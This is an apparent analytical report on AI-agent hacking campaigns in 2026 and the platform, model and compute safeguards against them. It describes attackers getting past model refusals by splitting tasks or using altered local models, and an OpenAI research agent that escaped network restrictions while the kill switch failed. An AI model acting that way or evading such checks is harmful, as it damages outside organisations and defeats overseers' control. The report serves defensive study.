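Unit 42 traced a Chinese-speaking hacker who directed a DeepSeek agent through Telegram messages. It counted more than 460 targets and confirmed 14 breaches. The hacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 also found signs of attacks on an unknown number of machines listed in a deleted file, so 14 is a minimum.

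All 14 breaches came from the hacker's manual work. Softprom's *AI-Agent Cyberattacks*, a blog post by a software distributor, credits the agent with attacking about 460 targets after a single command, but Unit 42's total includes targets the hacker attacked by hand.

A recovered session from May 2026 shows why the agent failed. The agent started with a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It downloaded a published exploit, found 84 installations through a search engine for internet-connected machines, and identified one running a vulnerable version, but that machine's settings blocked the attack. The agent then decided that Langflow was too rare to be worth more effort, compared other products, and switched to n8n, a program for automating office tasks.

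The agent found 25,209 exposed n8n installations in China. It sampled about 100, probed roughly 40 of them, and found three with vulnerable versions. The published exploit also needed a form that let anyone upload a file without logging in, and none of the three had one. The agent then scanned more than 50 others and found no usable form.

Unit 42 calls this a narrow failure because weaker default settings would have let the agent in. That is fair for these machines, but the agent relied on other people's exploits and found no new flaws.

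More agents might have found a victim, but the hacker did not need thousands of them to search. Finding no open form on 50 machines is statistically consistent with up to about 6% of all installations having one, or around 1,500 in China. Checking for a form is simple and repetitive, so an ordinary scanning program could have checked all 25,209 installations.

### Teams of specialised agents

CyberStrikeAI is a free, open-source program for penetration testing that divides an attack among 44 agents. TrendAI, Trend Micro's business security division, found a hacker using it in October 2026, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). The program handled every stage from reconnaissance to stealing data and writing reports, and could create fake login pages in Japanese.

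In a short period, the agents checked at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, 16 or more of them in Japan, and produced a report in the same format on each. TrendAI does not count these checks as breaches. It doesn't know which models the hacker used. The 44 agents may be specialised roles that the program calls on when needed, in which case far fewer would have been running at once.

TrendAI examined two other operations against Japanese targets at the same time. In one, a person led the attack and used a language model to help plan it and write tools. In the other, an experienced hacker who had run at least six campaigns since January used AI only to write tools and scripts. Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* (2026) concludes that the role of AI varies widely, but attackers still get in through outdated systems and configuration mistakes.

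BOSSAI, a network of 12 agents built by one person in Taiwan, is the best-documented example so far of how such a team is run. Some of the agents maintained the hacker's servers, and others looked for weaknesses and attacked. They targeted hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, including banks, universities and government emergency services. Acronis, the security company that investigated the network, confirms in *BOSSAI* breaches at universities and emergency services providers and the theft of medical and other personal data.

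Commercial models helped the operator build the servers but refused to look for or exploit weaknesses. Several replied with requests for proof that the work was legal. Chinese models also refused, some with lectures about cyber law. The operator then switched to models altered to remove their refusals and ran them on local machines. These models were weaker, had too little computing power and were prone to mistakes.

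The agents also sometimes produced more material than one person could handle. The earlier estimate of checking time implied one person could keep up with 60 agents. BOSSAI had only 12, which suggests the estimate was optimistic, at least for weak models that often make things up.

The operator had told the agents not to ask for help, which caused a different problem. The agents decided for themselves which targets to pursue, and they skipped a Honduran military base because they judged it to be outside their assignment.

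### More than 100 websites for about $5,000

The most productive campaign in the public record began on 25 September 2026, when a Chinese-speaking operator started using agents to attack online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. By mid-October the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and had succeeded at more than 100, according to *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (Satter, 2026). They appear to have used a mixture of DeepSeek's models and Claude Code.

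The operator ran them through Cairn, a free program that coordinates AI agents working on a problem. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) describes more than 20 Cairn control panels that probable criminals had left open to the internet. Snorre Fagerland, of the security company NorForge, tied 14 of the panels and more than 1,100 attack projects to this operation. Satter attributes it to one hacker, but Snorre also refers to a group, so it may have involved more than one person.

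In Cairn, each target is a separate project with a starting point and a goal. An agent adds each fact it discovers to a board that every agent on the project can read, then decides what to do next. The operator can also add hints to the board. Each project is therefore a small swarm, but projects don't share boards, so the agents attacking one shop cannot use the board to learn from an attack on another.

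The operator did very little during the attacks. The instructions for breaking in were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long, and software appears to have created the projects automatically. A typical project included a statement that another program had already checked that the shops were real and accepted orders. Snorre thinks the aim was to gain lasting access to shops and payment systems and make money from it later.

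Successful break-ins usually took about 23 hours. In one, the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched public records for related systems. They found a control panel with a subtle flaw in how it processed data and, after hours of trial and error, reported using it to run their own commands on the server. The DeepSeek agent managed much less in May with its downloaded exploits.

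Nobody has published the number of agents in this campaign either, but the timing gives an idea:

1,200 sites × 23 hours ÷ 504 hours in three weeks ≈ 55 sites at a time

This assumes that failed attempts took as long as successful ones. If the operator stopped some failed attempts early, the average would be lower. With one or two agents active on each site, the operation probably had between 50 and 100 agents running at once, more than in any of the other campaigns.

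Snorre estimated that each project used about $5 worth of tokens. The earlier cost example gives a similar figure, since an agent running DeepSeek V4.1-Flash at about $0.24 an hour would cost about $5.50 over 23 hours. But Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) reports that NorForge had no record of the tokens the agents used. The commonly quoted cost of $50 per breach depends on the $5 estimate and a success rate of about 10%.

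The number of breaches is also somewhat uncertain, because Snorre checked only some of them directly and the operators behind the panels had different standards for calling a job complete. When Satter contacted the victims, the home appliance maker SharkNinja confirmed a break-in at a separate product support site, which is worth much less to a criminal than a payment system. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and had no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information. Two smaller businesses also confirmed breaches. The agents clearly got into real companies, but Satter could not establish how much data they took.

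Several smaller cases suggest that this operator is not exceptional. Satter cites two reports by the Israeli company Gambit Security. One describes extortionists who used the Cursor coding tool to break into seven organisations, and the other describes agents that breached 25 companies and stole at least 600,000 credit card records. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes a hacker who often gave Claude only vague instructions and left it to find the weaknesses and write the exploits.

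### How large the groups were

| Campaign | Operator | Model | Agents | Targets tried | Known breaches | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group | Claude | Perhaps dozens | About 30 | "A handful" | Chose targets, built the software, supervised |
| Unit 42 case | One hacker in China | DeepSeek | One main agent | More than 460, some by hand | 14, all by hand | All the successful attacks |
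| CyberStrikeAI | Unknown | Unknown | 44, perhaps not all at once | At least 19 | – | – |
| BOSSAI | One person in Taiwan | Altered local models for attacks | 12 | Hundreds | Universities and emergency services | Built the network, sorted through results |
| Cairn campaign | One Chinese-speaking hacker or a small group | DeepSeek and Claude | Perhaps 50 to 100 | More than 1,200 | More than 100 | Chose the type of target, wrote short instructions |

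The number of agents is a poor predictor of success. One person with a single agent made 14 confirmed breaches, but the agent helped with none of them. The Cairn operator did far better than the person behind BOSSAI despite giving the agents less attention. The Cairn operator had stronger models, a narrow type of target and a goal that is fairly easy to check, which was to get a hidden program working on a shop's server.

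The largest count of machines comes from Japan's computer emergency response centre, JPCERT/CC. Since October 2026, it has found about 1,000 servers that hackers may have used for AI-driven attacks, according to The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026). Most of the servers were running tools such as ARTEX, an AI penetration-testing program. If one operator controlled them all, the campaign would be far larger than the others.

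The public evidence fits many separate operators better than one large one. ARTEX is easy for anyone to use, and the GMO security company tied only about 20 targets to one attack system and identified six others that used AI (EconoTimes' *GMO Says ARTEX Was Used in Attacks on Japanese Companies* (2026)). Together, a thousand small operations could do as much damage as one very large one, and they would be harder to stop because no single owner could turn them off.

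### What held the attackers back

These attackers' problems were with models, inference and their own time. None is known to have run short of sandboxes, and even 100 agents would need only a small part of one DSec server.

Access to a good model was the main obstacle for two of these attackers. BOSSAI's operator had to use weak models because better ones refused. The hacker in the Unit 42 case also tried Western models, but OpenAI's safeguards blocked some requests, and OpenAI disabled an account that it believes belonged to the hacker. But refusals don't reliably stop attackers. The state-sponsored group misled Claude by splitting up the work, and the hacker who breached 14 companies got around most of the safeguards on Claude Code and Codex.

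Some attackers also appear to be short of inference. TrendAI believes that one of the operations against Japan also targeted AI services to get large amounts of inference cheaply. In October, a hacker broke into user accounts at OpenCode, an AI coding platform, and spent the owners' money, as much as $1,700 in some cases (Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*). These cases support the earlier conclusion that an intruder would gain more from a training platform's AI chips than from its sandboxes.

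The skill of the models limited what the agents could do with their access. Even in the Cairn campaign, about nine in ten attempts failed. TrendAI says that AI has given attackers a bigger workforce, "but the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". The Cairn agents' attack on the control panel shows that this is no longer always true. But most known victims still had an outdated system or a configuration mistake, and adding more agents doesn't get attackers into a properly secured system.

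It is harder to judge how much human attention still limits attackers. SMBtech, reporting on TrendAI's research, suggests that the number of people in a hacking group may no longer limit the speed and scale of its attacks. The Cairn campaign supports this for break-ins, but BOSSAI does not. The Cairn operator also still has to turn access to more than 100 shops into money. If that takes a person several hours per shop, breaching 10,000 shops instead of 100 would bring little extra income for a long time.

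A training platform would help a campaign like Cairn's most if the campaign had many more targets. At 55 sites at a time, the campaign would take nearly five years to get through 100,000 shops, while 100,000 agents could finish in about a day.

However, the operator could run many more agents before needing a platform. DeepSeek's limit for V4-Flash would allow up to 2,500 at once, which would get through the same list in less than six weeks if DeepSeek did not notice and close the account. That is probably fast enough for a criminal selling access to shops, but it would be too slow for an attacker racing to use a newly announced flaw.

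### OpenAI's swarm and the attackers' swarms

In November 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, compared OpenAI's web research agents with the tools attackers use. *The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026) sets no minimum number of agents for a swarm, so even the small teams inside Cairn projects would count as swarms.

OpenAI's agents had no web browser. They stored results and passed on messages through public websites, which kept records that outsiders could follow. Attackers mostly use their own servers for this, which removes many of the traces. A criminal swarm as large as OpenAI's might therefore be harder to notice, even if its agents did much the same things.

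Fetterman identifies three habits that may carry over to attacks:

- Agents save their results somewhere lasting.
- They work in bursts, with pauses while the model reasons.
- They label their work in ways that can show how they have divided it.

Cairn's shared board is an example of the first habit. The second may be the most useful to defenders, because it shows up in the timing of the traffic that reaches a target. But when each target faces only one or two agents, its owner sees only the timing of those agents' traffic and can't tell how large the campaign is.

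Fetterman thinks early evidence suggests that swarms work well for cyberattacks if the job divides easily and the attacker is willing to pay for extra tokens. He borrows an example from Noam Brown of OpenAI, in which four agents solve a problem twice as fast as one and therefore cost twice as much. In general, if all the agents work the whole time,

relative cost = number of agents ÷ how many times faster they finish

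This stays close to 1 for separate targets, but coordinating agents on a single target adds overhead unless the speed-up is perfect. That may explain why the Cairn operator spread the agents over many shops rather than one.

The recorded attacks are still fairly weak evidence that coordination itself helps. Fetterman cites TrendAI's research on CyberStrikeAI as one example of attackers moving to multi-agent operations, but there is no confirmed number of breaches. In the Cairn campaign, the agents on each project shared what they found, but nobody has tested how well a single agent would have done against the same shops. The campaign's reach came mainly from running many projects at once.

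### Who is missing from the record

Most of these investigators sell protection against the attacks they describe. Unit 42's report, for example, lists Palo Alto Networks products that customers can use against this hacker's methods. AI developers also have reasons to present their models as powerful and their monitoring as effective. These incentives are a good reason to be careful with words such as "autonomous" and with estimates that outsiders cannot check.

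But several of the reports include details that make the threat look smaller. Unit 42 reports that every autonomous attack it could reconstruct failed, and Acronis devotes much of its summary to refusals and mistakes. In the Cairn case, reporters reviewed the hacker's records themselves and identified the victims, some of whom confirmed the attacks.

The more serious problem is that these cases came to light through mistakes by the attackers or their agents. The agent in the Unit 42 case started a file server in the wrong folder and exposed its owner's entire workspace. The Cairn operators left their control panels open, and TrendAI studied servers that hackers had left exposed. The public record therefore covers mostly careless attackers, who may also be less skilled and run smaller operations than those who stay hidden.

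State-backed hackers are probably the largest group missing from the Cairn panels. Snorre saw no obvious state activity there and assumes that such hackers know how to secure their panels. They appear to use AI heavily. The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 found that state-affiliated Chinese groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine tasks to AI and using it to write malicious software, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). TeamT5 could not always tell which models the groups used, and the increase may have other causes too.

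These gaps affect the three routes to an attack differently. Many criminals are careless, so if they often ran thousands of agents at once, investigators would probably have found at least one such operation by now. The absence of a known case is therefore reasonable evidence that outsiders rarely work at that scale, but much weaker evidence against owner misuse. A state or company that attacked from its own platform with its own model would have no outside AI provider to report it and would be unlikely to leave a control panel open to the internet.

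## Safeguards on platforms, models and computing power

Most safeguards work against only some of the three routes to an attack. An owner can switch off the controls on its own platform. An agent that attacks without instructions already has a model and a sandbox, so it doesn't need to rent them. The safeguard strengths in this table are rough judgements.

| Safeguard | Step it affects | Owner misuse | Outsider | Unprompted attack |
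|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed outbound access | 2: reaching outside targets | None | Moderate | Strong if it holds |
| Separation between sandboxes | 2 and 4: reaching targets, working together | None | Weak | Strong if it holds |
| Limits on sandboxes per user | 4: large numbers | None | Moderate | Weak |
| Monitoring and fast shutdown | 2 and 4: cuts an attack short | None | Moderate | Moderate |
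| Refusals and misuse detection | 3: skill | None | Moderate for closed models | Moderate when switched on |
| Restricted release of models | 3: skill | None | Moderate for some months | None |
| Identity checks by cloud companies | 5: capacity elsewhere | None | Moderate | Weak |
| Rules on access to AI chips | 1 and 5: capacity | Moderate for some foreign owners | Weak | None |
| Better-defended targets | 3: skill needed to break in | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

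Better defences at the target are the only measure here that helps whoever starts the attack.

### Controls on the platform

OpenAI's response to the attack on Hugging Face is the most detailed public example of a developer securing an agent platform. On 20 July, OpenAI cut off outbound access for its research sandboxes and required all of them to run in the better-isolated microVMs. It later removed the shared software server that the agents had used as a message board, and it paused research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each kind of job before letting it resume.

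Outbound access is now closed by default for high-risk jobs. They may use stored copies of web pages but must have no path to the live internet, directly or through another system. Other research jobs can fetch live pages only with case-by-case approval. These rules are stricter than DSec's lists of permitted services, which the training software can change during a task.

High-risk sandboxes also sit behind two layers of network control, one around the sandbox and one around the whole cluster. The layers help most if they fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose each has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that an agent can use. If the flaws are unrelated, there is a 0.01% chance that both layers fail, but if both depend on a flaw in a server they share, the chance is 1%. OpenAI's shared software server was a weakness of this kind.

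MicroVMs provide stronger separation than containers, but by DeepSeek's figures they need about four times as many servers. Sandboxes cost far less than AI chips, so a developer could add those servers without greatly increasing the cost of training.

A useful limit on how many sandboxes one user can start is harder to set. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, while ordinary training jobs on DSec often need thousands of sandboxes. A limit low enough to prevent an attack of that size would also stop much of the training. Limits work better against someone with a stolen login. If an employee normally starts 50 sandboxes, the platform can require approval before that account starts 5,000.

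Activity records help the owner find out what happened and whom to warn. OpenAI, for example, found the Medicare breach in its old records. To stop an attack in progress, someone also has to read the records quickly and have the authority to act. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that checks a model's internal activity at every token the model writes. The system passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning and tool use.

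OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system raising a concern. If the alert suggests that an agent has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported the 27 June decision to let the test continue, and this policy reverses the default behind that decision.

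OpenAI believes its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents spent more than two days exchanging messages before the break-in. But OpenAI made the estimate after studying the attack, so it is weaker evidence than catching a new attack would be. Even an hour's delay in monitoring would be too long if an agent needed only a few minutes on somebody else's server.

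OpenAI has since added a faster way to stop agents. By November, it could stop a research job's model from producing output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The job also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. At the speed in the earlier cost example, an agent would take about three more steps in 35 seconds, and 100,000 agents would take more than 300,000 in total.

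### How the new controls performed

The changes did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be searching a stored copy of the web during a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch also failed. Developers therefore need to test shutdown systems regularly, since they are most likely to use them when another control has already failed.

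OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models while it checked the repair and looked for other gaps. It also published guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe enough to continue. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models.

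By OpenAI's account, its safety case for the run that led to the September escape assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The safety case did not prevent the escape, but it stated the first assumption explicitly, so once the agent had disproved it, OpenAI had a clear reason to stop similar runs as well.

In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described further changes, including fully offline training environments. OpenAI also used its strongest models to attack the barriers around its own platform. They found weaknesses in the virtual machines, the network restrictions and the separation between tasks, which suggests that each barrier had been weaker than it looked. By November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI had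 concluded that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, and it was monitoring all internal use of models with tools.

### The cost to research

OpenAI said the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". By 18 August, the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned run was still on hold, as were many smaller jobs that did not yet meet the new standard. The September pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The two pauses add up to 25 days, though they covered different work and OpenAI continued some research during both.

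Monitoring requires computing power for as long as the agents run. OpenAI estimates that it takes about 20% as much as the inference it monitors, though this varies widely between jobs. At that rate, a developer running agents on 10,000 AI chips would need roughly 2,000 more to monitor them.

Competition makes these costs harder to accept. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic saw no need to pause when OpenAI did. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, as arguing that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race". OpenAI did so anyway after a very public failure, but a developer that has not had one may be less willing.

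### Controls on models

A model can refuse to help with an attack, and its provider can watch for misuse and close accounts. OpenAI found that the filters on its public products would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as high-risk. It also tried having a second model review an agent's riskier actions before they happen. In early experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record it examined from the July attack.

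These safeguards do not restrict owners, and developers sometimes switch some of them off to measure what a model can do, as OpenAI did before the July attack.

A provider cannot monitor or cut off someone who runs an open-weight model on private machines. Mittelsteadt and colleagues consider sophisticated attacks from such machines especially worrying, because neither the model's developer nor a cloud company would see them.

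Restricted release means giving a capable model only to selected users at first. It delays outsiders' access to similar capabilities until open-weight models catch up. AISI estimated in July that this took four to seven months. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. The delay helps most if defenders use it to fix their software. OpenAI calls this period a "defender's window" in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, its October policy proposals.

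### Controls on computing power

Cloud companies can check a customer's identity before renting out large numbers of machines or AI chips. This would make it harder for an outsider to build a substitute for a training platform, and would give investigators a name if the machines were misused. It might also stop agents from renting machines for themselves. But thieves and agents can avoid the check by taking over an existing account, so watching for sudden changes in account use is probably more effective against theft.

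Controls of this kind make substitutes harder to get, which strengthens step 5 and makes a training platform more valuable to steal. Identity checks therefore work best alongside better security on the platforms.

Governments can also restrict access to AI chips. Overseas data centres had let Chinese AI developers use advanced American chips without importing them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a note that month by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule could reduce the inference available to a Chinese developer or state agency that relies on rented chips, and inference is the scarce resource in a large attack. It does not affect chips that a company already has in China. It would also do little to stop small criminal groups, which can buy inference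 by the token or steal it.

Neither measure specifically covers agent platforms. A DSec unit runs its sandboxes on about 160 servers with ordinary processors, much like those of any medium-sized cloud company. A chip rule therefore affects only the separate machines that run the model.

The main laws on advanced AI focus on the models themselves. OpenAI (2026) wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to match California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework states that it depends on legal thresholds for computing power. Such laws may affect a training platform indirectly when its owner develops a large enough model. They probably would not cover a company that only rents out sandboxes, however many it runs.

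A rule based on the number of sandboxes would also work badly, because it would treat 380,000 mostly idle sandboxes as a greater danger than 700 active ones running a much better model. Rules about how the platform operates, such as requiring closed outbound access, secure records and a tested shutdown, would fit the evidence better. OpenAI has proposed something close to this. It wants governments to require AI developers, companies that host models, companies that build products on those models, and users to secure the systems they control.

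### Whether ordinary security is enough

Several security experts argued in September 2026 that organisations can manage attacks by AI agents with methods they already know (Johnson, 2026, *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*). Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne took the recent break-ins seriously but objected to people using them as "an excuse for these AI doomer arguments". Matt Hartman, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, listed practical measures such as monitoring agents, limiting their permissions and detecting unusual behaviour. He accepted that these would mean losing some capability and speed, and OpenAI's experience supports that.

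Matt Tait, who used to work at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, addressed the fear that a model could copy itself across the internet and become impossible to switch off. He answered that the most capable models need specialised machines that exist almost only in data centres. This argument is strong for the largest models but weaker for smaller open-weight ones, since Guan and colleagues' prototype worm ran one on hijacked laboratory machines. It also does not apply to an attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which the model stayed on OpenAI's chips and sent only commands elsewhere.

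Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might build a network of hijacked computers capable of "taking over the entire internet". Ciaran Martin, the former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" because it did not explain how the agents would break in, how the network would survive or how it would escape law enforcement. The recorded attacks support his point about survival. Hugging Face cut the agents off within days, and no known group of agents has kept control of a large number of outside machines.

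The SANS Internet Storm Center, a security research group, made a similar case about the Hugging Face attack in *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. It called the techniques mundane and said only the autonomy was new. It mainly advised isolating any system that runs code written by agents, giving accounts as few rights as possible, and using passwords and keys that soon expire.

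The main reply is that defenders may know what to do but be too slow. *The AI agent swarm that attacked Hugging Face is a warning* (Arntz, 2026) explains the "asymmetry problem" that Hugging Face described. Agents can make thousands of attempts that lead nowhere, and defenders have to find the few that matter before an attacker reaches something valuable. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that defences may soon fail if they depend on people to check systems and install updates.

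They also report research suggesting that a modest improvement in detection could sharply reduce an attacker's chance of success. In the earlier example of an attacker who must stop at the first alarm, doubling the chance of an alarm on each attempt cuts the attacker's chance of getting in from about 9% to about 5%. The benefit disappears if nobody responds to the alarm until the attack is over.

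Safeguards on commercial models can slow defenders down further. When Hugging Face's investigators tried to analyse the July attack with commercial models, the safeguards blocked their requests because the evidence contained many real attack commands. According to SANS Internet Storm Center, the investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. The agents they were investigating had no such filters. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) considered this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

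This problem is easier to solve than the difference in speed. A company can test a commercial model on real attack evidence before an emergency, and keep an open-weight model ready in case the commercial one refuses. Running the open-weight model privately also keeps stolen passwords and other sensitive evidence inside the company.

The experts are probably right that ordinary security would have prevented most of the attacks recorded so far, since most known victims had an outdated system or a configuration mistake. But it is hard to apply consistently. An agent still found a gap at OpenAI two months after the July attack, even though the company had specialist staff, a strong reason to be careful and models that could test its defences. A small online shop is therefore unlikely to do better by itself.

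### Agents that defend networks

Defenders can also use the same agents and platforms to search for flaws they need to fix. At the prices in the earlier cost example, running 10,000 agents with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash would cost a defender about $2,400 an hour, the same as it would cost an attacker.

Some evidence that this works comes from OpenAI's tests of its own platform and from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In 2025, AI-generated reports of flaws that did not exist flooded programmes that reward people for finding security problems. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that by 2026 curl was receiving more reports of confirmed flaws than before AI tools became common, even though many reports were still AI-generated. This suggests the reports had become useful, though it doesn't show how many of the flaws AI found.

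Defenders have some advantages in this search because they can examine private source code and test a program before releasing it, while an attacker may have only the finished product. But once a flaw is found, someone has to write a repair that doesn't break anything else, and every customer has to install it. GPT-6 Astra still failed to repair about a quarter of the flaws in CWE-bench in four attempts. Attackers sometimes start using a flaw within minutes of its announcement.

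Platform operators could also help detect attacks. Each victim of a large campaign may see only one or two agents, while the company running the sandboxes sees all of them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an international exchange in which AI companies, cloud providers and operators of agent infrastructure would share signs of attacks. This could work well when an outsider rents or steals capacity, but a state attacking from its own platform would have no reason to take part.

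### Whether developers should publish platform designs

DeepSeek's paper on DSec describes how to fit hundreds of thousands of sandboxes onto fairly few servers. The strongest argument against publishing such designs is that they could help organisations that already have AI chips but lack engineers who have run agents at this scale. Amazon's early difficulties suggest that this knowledge saves significant time. A state agency could use it to build a platform privately, with no outside company monitoring it.

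Agents can also learn from publications, as the July attackers did from ExploitGym's paper and code, according to OpenAI. A detailed description of a platform's controls could help an agent in the same way, and it could enter the training data of later models.

Withholding the general design of an agent platform would not keep an attacker from getting sandboxes, because free software and rented services already provide them. Publishing the design also doesn't supply the AI chips or the capable model that a large attack would need.

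Publishing the problems found on agent platforms also makes platforms safer. Other developers can learn from DeepSeek's account of agents forging requests and damaging file systems, and expect the same behaviour from their own agents. Amazon's report of sandboxes wrongly labelled as offline gave them a reason to check their own sandboxes. Outsiders need figures for a platform's capacity and use to judge whether a claim about "380,000 agents" is realistic.

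The benefits of publishing general designs, capacity figures and records of what went wrong outweigh the risks. The exact settings of a platform's network controls are of little use to outside researchers and could help intruders or the platform's own agents get past them. Developers can instead share those settings privately with testers and with other companies that run the same software.
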